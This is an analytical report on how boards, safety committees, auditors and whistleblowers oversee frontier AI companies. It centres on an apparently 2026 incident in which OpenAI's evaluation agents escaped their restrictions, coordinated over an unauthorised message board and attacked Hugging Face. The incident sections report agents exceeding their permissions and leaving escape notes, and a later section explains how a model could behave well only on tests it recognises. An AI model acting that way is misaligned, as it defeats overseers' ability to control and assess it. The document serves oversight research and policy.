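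The former directors' evidence calls for some care because Toner and McCauley had both voted to dismiss Altman, and because Elon Musk, whose lawyers used their testimony, owns a competing AI company. Murati gave similar evidence, complaining of "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*), but she too had criticized his management before the dismissal. Microsoft's admission about India is better evidence because it went against the company's interests.

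It seems very likely that the board lacked important information, but less certain that Altman meant to keep it uninformed. For oversight, the lack of information matters more than his intent, because a board that hears about a test too late can't stop it, even if the delay was an honest mistake.

Intent matters more when directors decide what to do next. According to Piedmont Exedra, the governance expert David Schizer testified that a board cannot accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely telling others that none was required. Molo had asked him to assume this had happened, so his answer is an opinion about what boards should tolerate, not evidence of what Altman did.

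### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident, and when?

OpenAI had both the SSC and a security team monitoring its research systems when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Employees noticed several warning signs, but these don't seem to have reached people who understood them. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it.

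| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not described any response |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert traced it to a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the evaluation |
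| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert revealed suspicious activity linked to an evaluation | Staff began stopping the evaluations |
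| 20 July | Credentials that OpenAI found matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

OpenAI's accounts of 27 June and 5 July are hard to reconcile. In its technical report, OpenAI says the June responders linked the alert to agents using an internal service as a message board. But it also says that it was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July incident, eight days later, that the message board existed. At least one team, and probably two, therefore had information those leaders needed. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

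Each warning might have looked minor or already solved, but together they showed that the agents kept finding ways around their restrictions, even after staff had blocked the previous workaround. Overseers are likely to miss this kind of pattern if only half of the bad news reaches them.

Reuters gives a slightly different account of the final days. It reported that staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. Reuters' sources also said that, before the attack, an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them.

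The same report suggests that some bad news never reached even the first layer of management. People familiar with OpenAI's testing said that the company often ran several evaluations at once, which produced too much data for employees to monitor every system in real time. Even overseers with the right to question staff could not learn from them about problems the staff hadn't seen.

Employees may also have got used to models breaking out of their isolated test environments. One told TIME anonymously that this had happened before and that "we always try to patch them", The Decoder reports. If staff thought of an escape as a bug, they would naturally have fixed it without telling a board committee.

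OpenAI hasn't said when its senior executives first understood the problem. According to the technical report, teams reported regularly to executive leadership after the company identified the scope of the activity. These regular reports probably began around 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Executives could have heard about the compromised internal service earlier, since staff opened a formal security incident on 5 July, but OpenAI hasn't said whether they did.

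Even less is known about the SSC. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July OpenAI was saying the committee oversaw its review of the incident, so the committee presumably knew about the attack by then. No public evidence shows that anyone had told it about the events of May, June or early July. METR and Redwood Research, the two AI safety organisations that investigated the incident, examined the agents' behaviour rather than what directors had heard.

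Whether the SSC knew about the warning signs affects who deserves the blame. If nobody told the committee, its power to demand safeguards was useless before the attack because the committee didn't know to use it. If somebody told the committee and it let the evaluations continue, better information rights would not have solved the problem, and OpenAI would need overseers with better judgment or more time.

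If the company had been required to report any unauthorised internet access, the SSC would have learned of the problem in late May, about six weeks before the attack. Its members might have accepted an assurance that staff had fixed it. But a second report in June and a third in July would have made that assurance much harder to believe, especially for Kolter, who had publicly said he was concerned about misbehaving agents.

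OpenAI has since tried to improve reporting within the company. Its monitoring software should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The company is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides whether to stop or restart an activity.

The published outline of these rules doesn't state when anyone must tell the SSC. The technical report separately says that the committee provides "independent Board-level oversight" of safety and security practices. OpenAI could fix this omission fairly easily by requiring staff to tell the committee's chair within a day about any alert serious enough to summon them at night.

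## Can overseers judge a frontier model for themselves?

A safety committee has to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Even if managers tell the committee everything they know, they may be wrong about the model's safety, so the committee needs someone who can examine the model properly and check their conclusions. How well that person can do this depends heavily on the access the company grants.

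### Five levels of access

The simplest way to check a model is to send it questions and read its answers, as any customer can. Researchers call this black-box access. The argument that it isn't enough goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). The paper points out that assessors with access to a model's weights can design stronger attacks, study how the model produces its answers, and train it further to see what else it can do. Assessors who also know how the company built and tested the model can work out where to look for problems.

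*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. With it, assessors can easily repeat their queries, use the same methods on any model, and see how the system behaves. This minimum doesn't rule out wanting more access, and companies can grant several levels between black-box and full access.

| Access | What an assessor can establish | What remains uncertain |
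|---|---|---|
| Querying the finished model | That a particular failure exists and a user could trigger it | How often rare failures happen, and what the model could do without safeguards |
| A version without some safeguards | How dangerous the model would be if somebody got past them | How hard it is to get past them |
| Reasoning traces and other intermediate outputs | Whether the model wrote down a plan to cheat or a suspicion that it was in a test | Whether the written reasoning is complete and honest |
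| Weights and fine-tuning (further training) | Whether the model has abilities that ordinary tests missed | How the company uses the model, and what its staff already know |
| Training records and internal documents | What the company rewarded during training and what its own tests found | Anything that staff never recorded |

If a filter blocks the answer to an assessor's question about biological weapons, the assessor learns something about the filter but little about the model. A committee therefore needs test results with the safeguards on and off. Companies can arrange such testing even for a competitor. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with some external safeguards relaxed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

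Reasoning traces can show why a model gave a reassuring answer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. Fine-tuning can test whether a model is unable to do something or just unwilling. If a little extra training lets a model pass a hacking test it had failed, the model probably had most of the ability already.

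Internal documents can reveal risks that querying a model would not. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one indicator in the private report that research was running 1.97 times as fast.

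In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but "less than two" was more reassuring to readers than "roughly two" would have been. An overseer who had read only the public report could easily have missed how close the models were to the threshold.

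Overseers still need to interpret internal evidence carefully. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, since people can finish many more small tasks without speeding up the whole project as much, but a committee that saw only the first figure might overreact.

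### What 300 clean tests prove

Even a very thorough assessor cannot rule out rare failures by testing a sample of uses. Suppose a model behaves well in 300 independent tests that fairly represent how people will use it. If its true failure rate were 1%, its chance of passing all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The assessor can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

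The shortcut for this calculation, which statisticians call the rule of three, is to divide three by the number of tests when there are no failures. At a 1% failure rate, a model that handles a million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the assessor would need about three million tests without a failure. That may be possible for short questions that software can grade, but not for tasks that take an agent several days.

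The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks unless it recognises them as tests, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. It would fail only 0.5% of tests, so it would have about a 22% chance of passing all 300. If it did, the assessor would conclude that the failure rate was probably below 1%, when in real use it was 5%. If the model recognised every test, running more tests would not reveal the misbehaviour.

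Reasoning traces can reveal some of these cases if the model writes down its suspicion. Assessors can also study what the model does during real work inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new failures that the company's existing tests missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design better tests. A committee should therefore ask for evidence from internal use as well as test scores, although a company must accept some risk to collect it.

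### Who can do the checking?

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could probably follow a technical dispute about a frontier model, but they are much less likely to have time to run the tests themselves. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Five committee members each spending two days a month on the same work would need more than a year.

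Outside evaluators can supply that time and expertise. They have less reason than managers to want a particular answer, but they have to learn how the company works and may leave before the next problem appears.

An internal audit team would consist of employees who are there all year, check other employees' work and report to the board instead of the managers. They would know the company's systems and could see confidential material without adding much risk of a leak. But they might hesitate to criticise people who could affect their careers, so the board's committee should have the power to appoint and dismiss the team's leader.

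Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group advises senior leadership, which can reject its recommendations, so the group is not an internal audit team in this sense. The internal teams that companies promised under the White House Accord could come closer to being one if they report directly to a board committee.

A committee can also demand a safety case, a written argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in models, is assessing four claims of this kind at OpenAI. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them:

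1. Training did not incentivize subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Part-time directors could examine this argument without reading thousands of transcripts. For example, they might notice that the third claim depends on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, the fact that staff had never caught it attempting subversion would be weak evidence that it hadn't tried.

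A safety case may still be wrong or one-sided, because the company usually writes it. Outside review can help. METR (2026) concluded in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its model, and METR objected to the sample size and how the company had framed the survey, among other problems. Few directors would have spotted all of these themselves.

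### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Their August 2026 report covers the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration", according to METR's *Featured Research*.

This was much deeper access than a customer gets. It helped establish that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which nobody could have learned by querying the finished models. But three people reading those messages and files for six eight-hour days would have had about seven seconds for each.

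The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they warned in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigation is good evidence of what broadly happened, but weaker evidence that nothing else went wrong.

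Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations, so some useful evidence did not exist. The investigators could study the agents' reasoning afterwards, but not how the monitors would have performed or whether staff would have acted on the warnings.

METR has since said that for experiments on unreleased models, it would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying a similar question. That would include the training code and the company's simulation tools.

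### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with ongoing access close to an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day.

In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the aim was to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged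 its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture. The first two exclusions seem fairly ordinary, but the third could matter for safety. If Anthropic adopted a design that made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, METR might be able to measure the effect but not examine the design itself.

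Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly challenge without revealing the redacted information. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier for evaluators, who would get more information and could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

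In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already ran a joint business group. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard because of the joint business group.

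OpenAI took longer. On 9 October it said it was still finalising contracts, according to Financial Express. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months |
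| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a broader study of monitoring still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |

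These projects are useful, but they don't amount to the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, a repost of an NPR report). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell the company before they can have a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a manager's mistake might reasonably give up.

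OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. The programme may well improve, but thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is probably what the SSC would most want to learn from an outsider.

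Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

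Publication doesn't guarantee that a company's overseers get the full findings. The White House Accord says that a board committee should receive the evaluators' reports, but it doesn't specify whether the committee should get the complete versions. It should, because its members already have a duty to protect the company's confidential information. Otherwise the people with the power to delay the model might see only the redacted public report and miss a serious risk that the evaluators found.

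### Secrets, security and delay

The companies' strongest objection to wider access is that evidence about risk may also be commercially valuable. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was separate from the embedded programme, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

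McCandlish has a point, since a report that warned about rapid progress while teaching competitors how to match it could do more harm than good. However, without the redacted evidence, readers can't easily judge which estimate of Anthropic's progress is best. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR partly addressed this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

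This objection applies much more to publication than to access. Anthropic let METR see the evidence but restricted what it could publish. It would be harder to justify hiding the same evidence from Anthropic's directors or the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who don't work for a competitor.

Security is a better reason to limit access itself. Anyone who copied a model's weights could run it without the company's safeguards, and every additional person with access gives thieves another target. OpenAI uses a secure on-site environment and Anthropic issues its own laptops, so evaluators can run experiments on the company's computers without taking the weights away. Evaluators could still remember secrets, so OpenAI's rules also provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

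When evaluators work on site, the company that owns the computers may be able to see what they are looking for. Employees also need to know what they may tell evaluators. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, while Korbak and colleagues said the company was developing its policies for that investigation as it went along. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious with outside evaluators.

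Delay is a serious objection if the evaluators arrive a week before launch. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, took eleven weeks. But evaluators who start during training can do most of their work while the company does its own, and a team that already knows the company's systems should need less time for the next model. Some delay will remain because evaluators occasionally find something that takes time to fix, and their findings are of little use to a company that would never delay a launch to act on them.

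### From voluntary access to audits

Companies currently choose their evaluators and decide how long each assessment lasts, so two "independent assessments" can differ enormously. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make these differences visible. They range from audits of limited duration to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A committee could use an audit's level, unlike a simple pass, to judge how much confidence the audit deserves.

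The proposal also calls for deep, secure and timely access, independent auditors, and audits that cover the whole organisation as well as its models. The wider scope matters for overseers because an audit of only a finished model could find it reasonably safe but miss that the company's agents had escaped from a test two months earlier.

Illinois' SB 315 includes a duty to undergo audits, whereas the current programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. A legal duty is harder for a company to abandon when an evaluator becomes inconvenient. Its value for oversight will still depend on what access auditors get. An auditor who could only query the finished model would nominally be conducting an audit, but could not have discovered the 70,000 messages and files at OpenAI, or the figures in Anthropic's private report from which METR calculated its 1.97.

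## Can employees take safety concerns straight to the overseers?

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic can report safety concerns anonymously, but their reports generally go to the company first. Neither company has clearly promised that a report will reach OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to give employees an anonymous way to take concerns past their own managers, and to share the reports with company directors.

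### What a working channel needs

Suppose an engineer discovers that the monitoring software was off during a risky test, and her manager tells her to leave the matter until after the launch. She needs to tell somebody outside management. If the company's hotline sends her report to the legal department, the lawyers who read it answer to the chief executive who wants the launch. A better recipient would be a member of the safety committee or an outside lawyer who works for the committee and passes on serious reports.

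An employee who raises a concern may want to stay anonymous. When WilmerHale reviewed Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal, employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, which cites The Washington Post. Altman was already back in charge, so anyone who criticised him to the investigators risked his finding out.

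Anonymity is harder to preserve in a small team. If only four people knew that the monitoring was off, a manager who sees the report can narrow the source to those four. The committee can help hide the source by asking several teams for their monitoring records. It also needs a way to write back, such as an online inbox that the engineer opens with a code, so it can ask her which test she meant.

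The engineer also needs protection from retaliation, because anonymity can fail. Retaliation is often hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of her former colleagues probably can't either. That uncertainty alone might persuade the engineer to keep quiet.

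Whoever receives the report should have a duty to investigate and reply by a deadline. Otherwise they can read it, assume the manager is dealing with it, and do nothing. A reply also helps to correct mistakes. For example, the committee might tell the engineer that a second monitoring system was running, and she might answer that it covered a different test.

Finally, an employee has to know what she may share with the oversight committee. If her evidence includes secret details of the model's design and she isn't sure she may disclose them, she might send only a vague warning that the committee can't act on.

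Managers may reasonably worry that a director who hears only the engineer's side will overreact. A proper investigation would include asking them for theirs.

### From exit agreements to reporting policies

In 2024, OpenAI's exit terms discouraged even former employees from speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

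In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't yet illegal. The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

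- Not to enforce agreements that ban criticism of the company over risks, or punish critics by taking away their vested equity
- To provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- To let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- Not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

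The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee could decide too early that the other processes had failed, and the company can't make published information secret again. A company with a good internal channel would have less reason to fear this commitment.

OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024 and published a Raising Concerns Policy that October. Anthropic's promises in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy included protection from retaliation and a commitment not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so its current reporting rules may differ from those in the table.

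| | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's October 2024 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | People inside the company, or the anonymous hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy |
| Does it reach the board? | OpenAI has made no clear public promise that each report will | The officer tells the board about substantial breaches, and complaints about the officer can go to a director |
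| Does it reach the oversight body? | It is unclear whether the SSC sees reports | The policy promises reports to the board, not to the LTBT |

Anthropic's policy had the more definite route to the board, but that route covered only breaches of the policy. An employee who thought the policy was too weak would have had nothing to report under it. Reports also went first to an officer within management, a job Anthropic gave to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders.

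### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, now sets a legal minimum of protection for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop these employees from reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate, and may not punish them for doing so.

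The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Large developers, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, have three further duties:

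1. They must provide a reasonable internal process through which these employees can report anonymously.
2. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and on any action they have taken.
3. They must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

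SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The rule is sensible because the employer holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

The quarterly reports should reach the SSC through its chair, who has an observer seat on OpenAI Group's board. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so the Act gives them no right to the reports, but they could request the reports under their agreement with the company.

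A quarterly schedule is slow, however. An anonymous report about the OpenAI agents that reached the internet in late May might not have got to the directors until after the Hugging Face attack in July.

SB 53 also protects too few people. An engineer who maintains servers might be the first to notice an escaped agent, but her job may not include managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the Act may not protect her. California's general whistleblower law does, but mainly if she reports something she believes is illegal. SB 53 lets the developer choose who receives the anonymous reports, so the recipient can be a manager.

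### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), he tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

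Grassley's bill would protect more people than SB 53, including former employees and independent contractors. It would cover reports about security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger. The last category should help with the problem the Right to Warn letter described, because the danger itself would not have to be illegal.

Another federal proposal, a package of AI bills, could displace state rules. It would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Whether SB 53's whistleblower protections would survive depends on the final wording.

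Neither proposal has much time left, because bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. All three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that might be more capable but harder to monitor.

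*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. In August, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni said he discussed it with a director and a senior executive, so he had an informal route to the board. He also said he shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

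On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to an outside researcher. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three deny giving any to anyone outside OpenAI.

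The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. The table draws on their letter, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
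| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive email by mistake within minutes |

On 8 October, Korbak and two colleagues published a letter to the SSC, the company's Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people dismissed, everyone at OpenAI had to guess what was allowed. They urged the company to bring in outside evaluators as it had promised, keep its models' reasoning monitorable, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They did not explicitly ask the SSC to investigate their dismissals or give them their jobs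 back.

OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day. They said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to the full statement in Financial Express. They also claimed the company's investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. But Wang wrote that OpenAI's leaders were saying they strongly agreed with the letter about monitorability, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

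There is no public evidence that the SSC replied to the letter or investigated the dismissals, though it may have done either privately. If it did neither, only management responded to the complaint about management.

### What remains unverified

OpenAI hasn't published its findings or said which information each researcher mishandled. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the dismissals to communication with METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the reason Korbak says he heard. OpenAI also told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals, and that it didn't object to Wang's access to the email itself. What it did object to in her case is unclear.

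OpenAI's silence doesn't prove retaliation. Employers often keep personnel matters private, and a detailed explanation might reveal the design secrets the company was trying to protect. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, since the best evidence for either side may no longer exist. Korbak replied that using such messages is basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Both sides could be partly right if OpenAI found real breaches but punished them more harshly because the three were outspoken.

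SB 53 might protect some of what the researchers did. Warning a superior about a dangerous model design could qualify if the danger was specific enough. Talking to METR or Greenblatt would not qualify, because the Act does not list outside researchers as recipients.

OpenAI faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said in a podcast interview that OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him for raising concerns with the board.

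The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. That hasn't happened, and OpenAI included METR among the four assessors it named in November. The researchers' claim that colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns is harder to check, because people who stay silent leave little evidence. The SSC could investigate it with an anonymous staff survey that managers don't run.

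### Settling in advance what staff may share

Anthropic points out that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. If employees could share anything they considered a safety concern, one of them might give a competitor the design of a new model. But that design may also be the evidence that the model is dangerous, as in the dispute over Astra.

The conflict is much smaller when the recipient is a director, who already has to keep the company's secrets. An employee who shows a director a model's design hasn't leaked it. A few kinds of information are exceptions, such as classified information from a military customer.

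Taking concerns to outside assessors is harder. Anthropic lists what METR's embedded evaluators may not see, so its employees are less unsure about what they can share. But the list includes model architectures, so an employee with a concern like Balesni's could not take it to METR and would need another route, perhaps the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board.

A company could write rules like these for each recipient before a dispute arises:

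| Recipient | What staff may share without asking | What needs permission |
|---|---|---|
| Directors and the safety committee | Anything relevant to safety, including model designs | Classified information |
| Embedded evaluators | Test results, incidents and doubts about safeguards | Model designs and customer data |
| Researchers with no contract | Published information | Everything else |
| Regulators | Whatever whistleblower law protects | Other confidential material |

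The rules should also cover practical details, such as which messaging apps staff may use and whether a manager may sit in on a conversation. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to NDTV.

Written rules might have prevented much of the argument over Korbak. If OpenAI had specified before the Hugging Face investigation what he could tell METR and through which app, it would be fairly easy to tell whether he had complied. Korbak has since called for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

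No set of rules covers every case, so employees also need someone who can answer borderline questions quickly. A lawyer working for the SSC could reply in writing within two days, and OpenAI could promise not to punish anyone who followed the lawyer's advice.

The SSC could also review the evidence before OpenAI dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. An employee who expected to lose their job might raise a concern just to delay the dismissal. Limiting the review to one week would make that tactic less useful, and OpenAI could suspend the employee's access to secrets during the review.

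## May overseers publish their findings and their disagreement?

An oversight body that can't stop a decision may still be able to tell the public about it. Suppose a safety committee votes three to two to let a company release a new model. What outsiders learn about that vote depends on which of four rights the committee and its members have.

| Right | What outsiders could learn | What might prevent it |
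|---|---|---|
| To publish regular reports | The committee reviewed the model and accepted the safeguards | The company edits the report or delays it |
| To publish without the company's approval | The tests were rushed | A confidentiality agreement or a director's legal duties |
| To record a minority view | Two members objected, and why | The committee's own rule that it speaks with one voice |
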